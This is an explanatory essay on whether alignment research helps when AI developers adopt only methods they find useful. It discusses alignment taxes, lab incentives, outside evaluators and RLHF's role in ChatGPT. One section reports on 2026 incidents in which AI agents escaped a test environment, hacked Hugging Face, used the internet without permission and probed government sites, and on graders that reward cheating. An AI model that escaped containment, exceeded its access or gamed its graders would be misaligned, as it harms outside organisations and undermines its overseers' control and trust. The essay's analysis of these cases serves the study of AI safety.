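# Can alignment research make AI safer if developers adopt only what they find useful?

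## The question, and what a reader needs to know first

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue the goals that their makers or users intend. Some of it is done inside the companies that train the most capable systems, but much is done in universities, in nonprofits and by independent researchers who post their results online. These outside researchers can publish a method, but it won't make models safer unless developers use it, and the researchers cannot make OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind do so. Applying a method requires access to the model, and the people with access work for companies that have customers, competitors and release dates. The question is whether alignment research is still a good way to reduce the risks from AI if these companies adopt only the research they find useful.

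### Who builds the models, and who gets to look at them

The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, or labs. There are only a handful, mostly because training such a model takes so much computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

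In the talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Paul Christiano said that an AI system may fail to do what people want because it lacks the competence or because it isn't trying to. Competence might well improve as AI advances, but the second problem, which alignment research addresses, will probably persist. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano thought it fairly apt to compare a system that isn't trying to do what people want to a bad employee. If the employee is far more capable than the employer, any compromise between what the two want may go badly for the employer.

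Outside researchers seldom get close access to frontier models. Even evaluators whom developers invite to test models for dangerous abilities typically get limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). For example, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it could query the model and read its raw reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its write-up. METR understood this review as a check for trade secrets and changed no conclusions because of it. It also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

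Outside evaluators gained closer access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work with the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.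 Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

These rights let an outsider look and report, but not decide how a company trains a model or when it releases one. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), about a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, states, "The safety of our models remains our responsibility."

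### From publication to use

Even a lab that wants outside help needs several steps to turn a paper into a safer model. Adoption here means a developer's actual use of a method or finding in training, testing or monitoring its models. Before that can happen, someone at the lab has to read the work. A citation in a lab's own paper shows only that this first step has happened. Someone then has to test the method on the lab's models, which are larger than anything most outsiders can experiment on and were trained on data that outsiders have never seen. Plenty of methods presumably fail at this stage. If the test goes well, a team may use the method in one model. It may or may not keep using it for the next, by which time the code and the team may have changed and newer methods may be available.

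Outside researchers mostly cannot tell how far their work has got along this path. Necula (2026), in *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research*, proposes that labs routinely report what they find when they try independent researchers' methods on their proprietary models, and asks how outsiders can tailor their research without those reports. The lack of reporting also makes adoption hard to measure, because outsiders cannot distinguish a method that a lab uses daily without saying so from one it tried and dropped or one it never looked at.

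Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) went all the way from research to use in a real model, though largely inside one company. RLHF trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a language model that only continued the text it was given, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Jan Leike, who was leading alignment work at OpenAI, described the process in the winter of 2022–23 in the blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. It took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of the post, the team could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. So the first use in a real model is probably the hardest step, and a method that gets past it has a decent chance of staying in use.

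A theory of change is the chain of steps that leads from a piece of work to a better outcome. Adoption is only one of those steps. A method that every lab is sure to use but that barely lowers the risk is worth less than one that labs are unlikely to use but that would lower the risk a lot.

### How much the premise claims

The claim that research has to go through developers has a weak form and a strong form, which are easy to confuse. In the weak form, technical work takes effect mainly through adoption. In the strong form, nothing else influences developers, including laws, public campaigns and embarrassment.

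The weak form leaves other routes open, even for technical work. In November 2026, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. The report raised concern about how close the top companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and NPR found people in the field calling for new regulation of the practice. This happened without any developer adopting anything, and any law that results would bind labs whether or not they find it useful.

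The strong form does not easily explain the events that led to the embedded evaluators. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee-like access". According to NPR, he did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public worry about catastrophic risk was high, and Anthropic had said it would set up such a programme itself. Mowshowitz reads Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's, and adds that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The attack, bad publicity and Anthropic's move seem to have prompted OpenAI to act, without anyone offering it a better training method. The result was access for observers, which was less than Altman had promised and short of a change in how OpenAI trains its models. A defender of the strong form could reply that OpenAI found the programme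 useful for its reputation. But if "useful" is defined that broadly, the strong form is true by definition.

The weak and strong forms lead to different advice. Someone who accepts only the weak form will tell technical researchers to think hard about what labs can use, but can still support legislation, protest or a treaty. The strong form implies that these political efforts are wasted, and that making AI safer depends entirely on whether the research that labs will adopt actually helps. If it doesn't, only someone who accepts the weak form has an alternative to recommend, which is political action.

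### The alignment tax

Safety methods often require developers to give something up, which is a reason not to adopt them. The alignment tax is whatever performance, computing power, money or time a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, and Christiano popularised the term, according to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*. At one extreme there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning the system removes all of its performance, so alignment is impossible for practical purposes and the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. Real cases presumably fall somewhere in between.

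The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* summarises two responses that Christiano distinguishes. One is to get developers to accept this tax, either by persuading a single company or by helping several to coordinate so that none loses ground to the others. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is a modest example of such coordination, since evaluation takes staff time and money. How much tax a company will accept depends on how hard others press it, and Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research has tried to model this relationship.

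The other response is to make the tax smaller. Researchers can advance the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align, or reduce the tax on aligning the kinds that developers already use. OpenAI took the second approach with InstructGPT. The first version got worse during training at some standard tests of question answering and translation, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in data from GPT-3's original training. Outside researchers can do this kind of work without anybody's permission, which must be part of its appeal.

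Leike sorts alignment taxes by what the developer gives up. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned version. It can be measured by the extra computing power needed to match that version's performance. If the aligned model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%. (Leike gives 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but three extra answers on a tenth of the tasks come to 30%.) DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had a performance tax in a looser sense, because its cautious safety measures interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and won more users, though Leike grants that the products differed in other ways.

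A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, such as researchers' time and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT is 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. For GPT-3, the delay was nine months.

How much tax a developer can bear depends on what the model is for. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily. An AI system that does alignment research has no customers to lose. If the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax on that work would raise the cost to only 11%, which a company might well pay.

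The tax can also be negative. People who compared answers preferred a small InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times its size. Most customers also preferred InstructGPT, because a model that isn't trained to be helpful is hard to use. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) asks whether alignment work could aim for this result. Developers don't need to be persuaded to adopt a method that improves their product. But such a method is harder to classify as either alignment research or capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety.

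### Timelines, prosaic alignment and the three views

Timelines are estimates of how long until AI can do most intellectual work, including AI research. They matter for adoption because a method that takes years to get from a paper into regular use won't help if powerful AI arrives before then.

Prosaic alignment, such as RLHF, is work on aligning systems built with current machine-learning methods, without any new theory of intelligence. Some researchers, notably at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have doubted that anyone can align such systems, and have wanted a much deeper understanding of intelligence first. Prosaic work has a practical advantage because it fits the models labs already train. Researchers disagree about whether it will still work on much stronger models, and Leike expected the same techniques to stop being enough at some point.

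People who accept some form of the premise have drawn three conclusions from it. Some hold that labs do adopt alignment work when it is useful to them and easy to adopt, so researchers should produce more of it. Others hold that the work labs adopt mainly speeds up AI development. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a reason for this view: most research that helps people point AIs at a goal probably also helps them make AIs more capable. Still others would rather work on slowing AI development and on putting other kinds of pressure on the labs, such as through law and public opinion.

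## The case for working through adoption

When Paul Christiano set up the Alignment Research Center in 2021, he was an outsider with no authority over the labs, so he planned to offer them research they could choose to use. The center's first projects would look for ideas about algorithms, ideally a whole algorithm, that worked well in practice, that labs could adopt immediately, and that would put people in a much better position to align later systems. If the search succeeded, Christiano planned to describe the results publicly, talk to people at labs, and consult for labs that wanted help with implementation. He would also advise people who were pressing labs to take alignment seriously, so that they knew what to ask for. He was reasonably optimistic that labs would adopt the ideas.

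He saw some value in the work even if they didn't. Alignment researchers would have a proposal they all felt good about and could argue for together, and any lab serious about alignment would know what to do. In the longer run he hoped to offer advice so well justified that following it would be a clear sign of good practice. A lab that only wanted to look responsible to its employees, funders or competitors might then follow it too.

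One advantage of this plan is that few people have to agree to it. A law needs a majority and a treaty needs the agreement of rival governments, but a handful of engineers at a lab can decide to try a method that takes few resources. The plan also suits people who expect labs to keep building stronger models whatever outsiders think. If they are right, it is better to have a safer way to build those models that is ready and easy to use.

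### Pressure and inconvenience

In October 2021 a reader asked the staff of Redwood Research to imagine that it was 2035. Redwood had built tools that made the best models far less dangerous at hardly any cost in performance, but too few of the richest labs were using them to prevent disaster. What had happened? Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, answered with a simple model. A lab builds aligned models if the pressure on it to use sufficiently reliable alignment techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them. With P for pressure and I for inconvenience, the lab uses a technique when

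P > I

To compare I and P, we can measure both in money. I is what the technique would cost the lab, including the cost of trouble and delay, and P is the most the lab would pay to use it.

Shlegeris lists five sources of pressure on a lab: its leadership, employees, investors, regulators and customers. He points out that the same groups get companies to spend money on animal welfare or reducing environmental damage.

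His list of inconveniences is more surprising, because he assumes that the technique is competitive, meaning that it produces an equally good model at a similar training cost. Even so, a lab may have to change its tools. His deliberately silly example is a technique that requires Haskell, a programming language in which it is harder to make mistakes than in Python. Machine learning isn't fundamentally harder in Haskell, but all the existing libraries are in Python, and a lab would be extremely reluctant to rewrite them. A technique may also have more components than the lab's current process, or require skills that the lab lacks. Shlegeris had the impression that machine-learning researchers find it annoying to deal with the people who label data, and so underuse techniques that depend on them. Finally, a technique may require a capable and independent red team (people who look for faults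 by attacking the system), and the lab has to take that team's concerns seriously.

A lab may therefore leave a good technique unused for three different reasons. First, it may not care, in which case P is close to zero. Shlegeris said he would be "kind of surprised" by this. He thought that people worried about AI risk could persuade basically any existing lab to do fairly easy things, especially if they put a large part of their resources into influencing a few decisions. Second, the lab may care somewhat but find the technique too inconvenient. He thought preventing this was much of the point of applied alignment research, which tries to make ideas for aligning systems work in practice. Third, the technique may not be competitive, and then even a lot of pressure might not be enough to get it adopted.

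He also guessed at the size of the problem. Perhaps 30% of the risk from AI accidents, he said, comes from situations where people had more or less solved alignment in time but the labs didn't use the solutions. In the same session he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 25%, so unused solutions would account for at most 7.5 percentage points. That is a great deal of risk for anyone to be able to reduce by making things more convenient. But by the same guess most accident risk comes from cases where there is no adequate solution to adopt, and there convenience is no help. (These were rough guesses, and he warned that two hours of thought might noticeably move some of his numbers.)

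### Three invented methods

To see what the inequality means for a researcher choosing a project, suppose a lab would pay up to $10 million a year for any one alignment method.

Method A would cost the lab $12 million a year, mainly because the inventors wrote the code for software that the lab doesn't use, so the lab turns it down. Outside researchers then rewrite the code, try it on larger models and fix what breaks, which brings the cost down to $4 million. Now P is greater than I, and the lab adopts the method, although it is no more worried about AI than before.

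Method B costs $40 million a year because skilled people have to check the model's work by hand. Nobody can see how to get the cost below $30 million, so engineering alone won't get the method adopted, but research on the danger it guards against could. Suppose the lab's leaders consider that danger speculative, and researchers then catch the lab's own model doing the dangerous thing. If the evidence raises what the lab would pay to $50 million, the lab will adopt method B at the original price.

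Method C makes the model so much worse that customers would leave for a rival, costing the developer $2 billion a year. If the loss of ability is inherent in the method, engineers can't remove it, and a paper is unlikely to persuade one company to give up that money while its competitors give up nothing. A rule that applied to every company could work, because customers would have no better model to switch to and much of the cost would disappear. Shlegeris allows for something like this when he says that enough pressure could presumably make the whole world use techniques that weren't very competitive. Alignment researchers can create that much pressure only by giving lawmakers a reason to act.

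In practice researchers don't know P. Suppose they know only that the lab's limit is between zero and $20 million, with every figure equally likely. Cutting method A's cost from $12 million to $4 million then raises the chance of adoption from 40% to 80%. Cutting method B's cost by the same amount, from $40 million to $32 million, leaves the chance at zero. So work on convenience is most useful for methods that a lab has nearly decided to use, and researchers benefit from knowing which methods those are.

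Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said that its applied research aimed to make alignment techniques cheaper and easier to use for labs that were already fairly motivated to use them. Redwood would try the techniques on a small scale and work out the practical problems, and the people who had done this could then help the labs. It had no plans at that time to push labs to put more effort into alignment.

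*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as varying with how capable a technology is, so a method with a low tax on this year's models may have a high one on next year's, or the reverse. To cope with this, Shlegeris suggested that every year researchers apply the best alignment techniques they have to the most capable systems available and fix what goes wrong. When a lab built a system that could be dangerous, it could then hire people who had practised this work.

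The model depends heavily on techniques being "sufficiently reliable". Employees, customers and regulators often can't tell a reliable technique from an unreliable one, and a lab that mainly wants to relieve their pressure will choose the most convenient technique that satisfies them. Making a good method convenient doesn't help much if a worse one is even more convenient and looks just as good to them. This is a reason to value Christiano's idea of advising the people who apply the pressure.

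### Methods that pay for themselves

A negative alignment tax puts I below zero, so even a lab that felt no pressure would use the method. The 2024 essay that argued for seeking such methods described the ideal one as guaranteed to remove the existential risk and so useful for capabilities that nobody trying to build advanced AI could compete without it. No method that good exists, and the essay presented RLHF as an imperfect early example of a negative alignment tax, and one that probably wouldn't scale.

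One objection from readers of the essay was that even a method with a negative tax has an opportunity cost. Suppose an alignment method would add $20 million to a lab's sales for $5 million of work, while a capabilities project would add $50 million for the same $5 million. The alignment method is profitable, but a lab with only one free team will pick the capabilities project because it makes more money.

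Another objection was that a technique can have two uses, only one of which has no net drawback for the developer. An AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it will make fewer mistakes, which benefits its developer. Having it also consider whether those consequences are ethical takes a little longer, and the developer can skip that step. Researchers therefore shouldn't count the whole technique as a gain for safety just because the lab has adopted it.

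A third reader asked which comparison matters, since alignment work might make AI more useful on average and still leave a safe version of some very powerful system harder to build than a dangerous version. The essay's reply accepted this and narrowed the proposal a good deal, to methods with the alignment benefit built in, so that a developer couldn't get the extra capability without it.

### Spending a lot on very few tasks

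Some safety measures will always be expensive, and the usual view is that competition rules them out. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, answers that this assumes the lab pays the tax on everything its AI does. It could instead keep the expensive treatment for the small share of tasks where a failure would be catastrophic. If a fraction f of the work costs m times as much as usual, the total cost rises by

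f × (m − 1)

With m at 100 and f at 0.1%, the rise is about 10%. Gooen suggests two ways to pick out the critical tasks. People could learn to recognise them, and he expects some to be obvious, such as developing and deploying frontier models. Companies could also arrange their processes to confine critical work to one small place, much as they let a few trusted employees use the company's bank account and have everyone else file a request. If this works, research on methods that cost 10 or 100 times as much as normal could be well worth doing, though it would look useless to anyone who assumed a lab must apply one method everywhere.

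The result depends heavily on f. Gooen writes of reserving the costly systems for less than 1% of tasks, but at a full 1% the same hundredfold cost nearly doubles the total. f also has to be a share of the computing cost, not of the number of tasks, because developing a frontier model takes far more computation than answering a customer's question. If the critical 0.1% of tasks are ten times as long as the average task, they make up about 1% of the cost, which also nearly doubles the total. Even a 10% rise is roughly the level Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. However, customers with critical tasks may be willing to pay. Gooen expects that if a company charged a hundred times the price for a more robust agent today, people would use it for some of their most important work.

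A reader of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked by what measure tasks would rank in the top few per cent, and noted that labs already screen prompts for dangerous uses and watch their strongest models most closely. The reply was that such screening mostly refuses hazardous requests, whereas the proposal concerns legitimate work that has to go right, such as changes to an important database. Gooen concedes that the idea fails if risk turns out to be spread across too many kinds of task, though he doesn't expect that.

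### Ten concerned people at a careless company

In 2021 Shlegeris would have been surprised to see a lab ignore even easy measures, but by January 2025 he was planning for something close to that. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company that occasionally talks about AI risk but, apart from ten of its staff, doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models will work against it. He thinks it is "scarily plausible" that the company with the most capable AI will be like this, and very likely that at least some companies will be if many have powerful AI at the same time.

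Much safety planning assumes a far more careful developer. Shlegeris describes one that wants less than a 1% chance of its AIs escaping in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if the model is trying hard to defeat the safety measures. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to those limits. The ten people in his scenario lack the support a careful developer would give. They can get things done only because the company, like many start-ups, lets staff pursue their own projects, and they have to make leaving them alone easier for the company than firing them.

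In the earlier inequality, P is nearly zero, so I must be too. Shlegeris concludes that the ten people's measures must be cheap, and that they must be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will drop anything that makes another team's work harder. A measure can be as complicated as the ten people like if the complexity stays inside their own team.

There will be many more concerned people outside such a company than inside it, and those outside can prepare measures that ten people inside could run. Shlegeris suggests that if one careless company is clearly ahead, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research that the leader can adopt over reducing the risks from their own models.

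Commenters on the post disagree about how much computing power the ten would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines 3% of the company's total. The commenter who had persuaded him to go that high started from 1%, since the company might have around 1,000 researchers, and argued that the ten could get more because some of what they wanted would be reasonable for reasons besides safety. Rohin Shah, drawing on experience at Google, accepted 1% as a starting point but lowered it to perhaps 0.3%. He argued that the ten aren't a capabilities team that needs a lot of computation, and that their work should be less useful to the company than what its other researchers do, or those researchers would already be doing it.

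For a company that spent $10 billion a year on computing (an invented figure), these shares would come to $300 million, $100 million and $30 million. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had offered that team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, and then, in the commenter's words, "yanked" it. The comparison is plausible, because the offer averaged 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had at the time, and 3% of its current total would be more than that if the total has since grown by more than two thirds.

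But Shah didn't think the number mattered much, because he believed people could do useful safety work with 0.3%. He objected most to the other requirement, writing that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make somebody's workflow harder. Production systems are complex, and the companies that build them work under many constraints that outsiders don't see. A commenter who agreed with him said such systems normally only just work. Anyone who wants to change one has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

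One reply was that Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly be dealing with AI that the company used internally. Shah also softened his claim in an edit, allowing that the ten could check internal uses of AI after the fact without troubling many people, especially if they combined this with analysis the company wanted. Someone else proposed safety measures that make the main product better. The last two suggestions would give the company something it wants along with the safety measure, so that it has a reason to tolerate the trouble.

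There may be worse obstacles than workflow. A comment in the same thread lists several:

- The company may keep its teams from sharing information, so the ten can't see where the risks are.
- It may conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause problems, and stop hiring them.
- Once AI has automated most of the work, a small trusted group may run the important project in secret.

Shah thought that information flows poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, without any special policy to cause it. Having to pester colleagues for information was one of the burdens he had meant from the start.

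Overall I would rank low compliance overhead above cheapness, going by what both sides accept.

Ten people at a developer may be able to do something useful with 0.3% of its computing power, but they can't get far with a measure that needs the cooperation of a hundred busy colleagues. An outside researcher can help them by developing measures they can carry out without asking colleagues for favours.

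### Whether failing agents give labs a reason to pay

Working through adoption would be easier if labs lost money when their models misbehaved, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous hacks by their models, though only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test.

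Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million, which is small for a frontier developer. The disruption was probably worse. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this. In September it halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 24 October that training had resumed.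 In the meantime, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

A lab that expects such losses has a selfish reason to pay for prevention. If an incident would cost it $500 million (again an invented figure) and a method cuts the yearly chance of one by ten percentage points, the method is worth $50 million a year to the lab. That would justify paying for method B above, even if the lab's leaders never considered the risk of catastrophe.

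OpenAI's behaviour before and after the breach fits this account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided not to stop the test. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that "we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", and that this changed in 2026 because misalignment had begun to affect the outside world in new ways. So OpenAI responded much more to harm to another company than to internal evidence of danger. That is discouraging for researchers who hope to put pressure on developers with demonstrations alone.

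It is hard to say how much of the change was commercially motivated, because lawmakers were pressing the labs at the same time and OpenAI gave safety as its reason. Constantin also reports that a second trigger for the summer pause came on 7 August, when an unreleased model did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own rules. The pause may also have disrupted OpenAI's work less than it sounds. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes computing power that "moved rather than stopped" while the restrictions were in force, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

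OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*) that its changes include tighter security, less internet access and better grading of its models' alignment. Containment measures like the first two may be the quickest way to stop the incidents, and a lab can adopt them without understanding why its agents misbehave. But Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that training causes the misbehavior, because an automated grader that misses cheating rewards it and so makes it more likely. If he is right, a lab has to solve part of the alignment problem to get agents it can sell.

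The commercial reason applies only to failures that someone notices and that hurt the developer. Forlini reports that most of the 19 cases OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October took place in May or June, and that the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later. A failure that never came to light would have cost the company nothing. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer, so even a lab that calculated its own losses perfectly would spend too little on preventing one.

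The cases also count against Gooen's proposal. In one that OpenAI marked as critical, the agent was assigned to look up public data, which nobody would have put among the riskiest 0.1% of tasks. The danger came from what the agent did along the way. A company can still reserve its most expensive measures for work with obviously high stakes, but it would need cheaper measures for everything else.

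Labs also don't all feel the same pressure. Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, but in August it saw no need to slow down, according to Constantin. By then OpenAI was paying for its extra monitoring itself, and a rival with less serious incidents had less reason to do the same.

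## The case that adopted research speeds up AI more than it makes it safe

Developers are most likely to adopt alignment work when it is profitable, which is the main reason to worry about relying on adoption. If labs adopt only what is useful to them, they will mostly adopt research that improves their products. Better products attract customers and investors, whose money pays for larger models. Research meant to make AI safer may then mainly speed up the development of powerful AI.

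Suppose outside researchers publish 100 methods that are all equally good for safety, and 20 of them also improve the product. If labs adopt only those 20, every adopted method speeds AI up, even though most of the published methods would not. The 20 are as good for safety as the other 80, so they aren't necessarily harmful, but anyone judging them has to weigh their safety benefits against the speed-up. To show that the speed-up usually outweighs the safety benefits, critics need evidence about what labs have actually adopted.

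In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Richard Ngo argues from the history of the past decade that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI, and that "alignment research" no longer describes a kind of work that is reliably good for the world. Ngo worked on DeepMind's safety team from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He objects that people who promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities tended to do the opposite, and that hardly any of them have publicly examined why. He doesn't claim to be confident that speeding up AI was bad, because he doesn't think he can reliably do the reasoning needed to show it.

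### What alignment researchers built at three labs

Dario Amodei, who is now Anthropic's chief executive, ran OpenAI's safety team when the company was scaling up its first language models. He pushed for larger ones, partly because he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. According to Ngo, he later led the effort to scale GPT-3's training to 10,000 processors. In 2021 another OpenAI researcher, John Schulman, was working on WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him giving an alignment reason for it, roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. One person on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". (A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument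 was obviously a poor one.)

DeepMind paid relatively little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper presented the work as alignment, but Ngo considers the work important for Gemini, which became Google's main AI product. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected the approach to fail but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

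Anthropic's first paper described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless as a way to study alignment directly. No such general assistant existed, so the company had to build one. Ngo finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment. He has a similar objection to automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the research, because a model that gets better at this will also get better at capabilities research. An earlier essay in his series, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, lists automated alignment research among the strategies likely to repeat past mistakes.

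Researchers who hold back useful ideas can also miss out on recognition and funding. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, commented under Ngo's essay that in early 2023 his group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, including giving them space to write out their thinking. The group wrote up none of them because they would obviously have advanced capabilities. Kulveit says that people get almost no credit for this restraint. If his group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and become better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2026. So besides labs choosing the methods they find useful, funders and employers probably tend to favor the researchers who develop such methods.

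Another commenter cited *Safetywashing*, a paper they had worked on. *Safetywashing* found that about half the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with general capabilities, including benchmarks of how well models match human preferences. This is good evidence that the distinction between safety and capabilities has become less clear, but weaker evidence that adopted safety research speeds up AI. More capable models tend to score better on these tests, but people who work on improving the scores don't necessarily make models more capable.

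### How RLHF works, and why alignment researchers wanted it

RLHF is the hardest case for people who argue that adopted research makes AI safer, because alignment researchers developed it for safety reasons and all three labs used it to build chatbots.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explains why he worked on RLHF at OpenAI. He thought the simplest plausible alignment strategy was to have people rate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the model to take the actions they rated highly. He expected this to cause problems, because people may be unable to tell what an action will lead to, and a model might behave well until it could do serious damage too quickly for anyone to respond. He wanted to work on these problems, but before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human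 judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong later. He worked on RLHF to show them that it was practical, and to provide components for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

The first version trained AI to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. Human feedback was evidently affordable, since Christiano and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* that 5,000 human judgments took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

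OpenAI then applied the method to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
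3. The first model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and the reward model scored its answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the first model to get higher scores, without any person having to rate these answers.

The first step is ordinary supervised learning, or imitation. The other two steps let the model learn from far more answers than people could read, because the reward model rates answers in place of the contractors.

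Contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions.

The training that customers wanted also made InstructGPT safer in some respects. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the information provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

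### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. UBS analysts could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. Ngo counts the launch among the events that have most accelerated AI. If RLHF made the launch possible, the researchers who developed RLHF bear much of the responsibility for that acceleration.

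In his defence, published that same January, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and developers could fix obvious problems in other ways. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, replied that he was very confused by this, because he saw RLHF as approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

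In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano answered that other differences mattered much more. ChatGPT talked directly to the public instead of being a tool for software developers, and it was much easier to try. People also hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so any decent chatbot would have surprised them. He thought a chatbot trained by imitating good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

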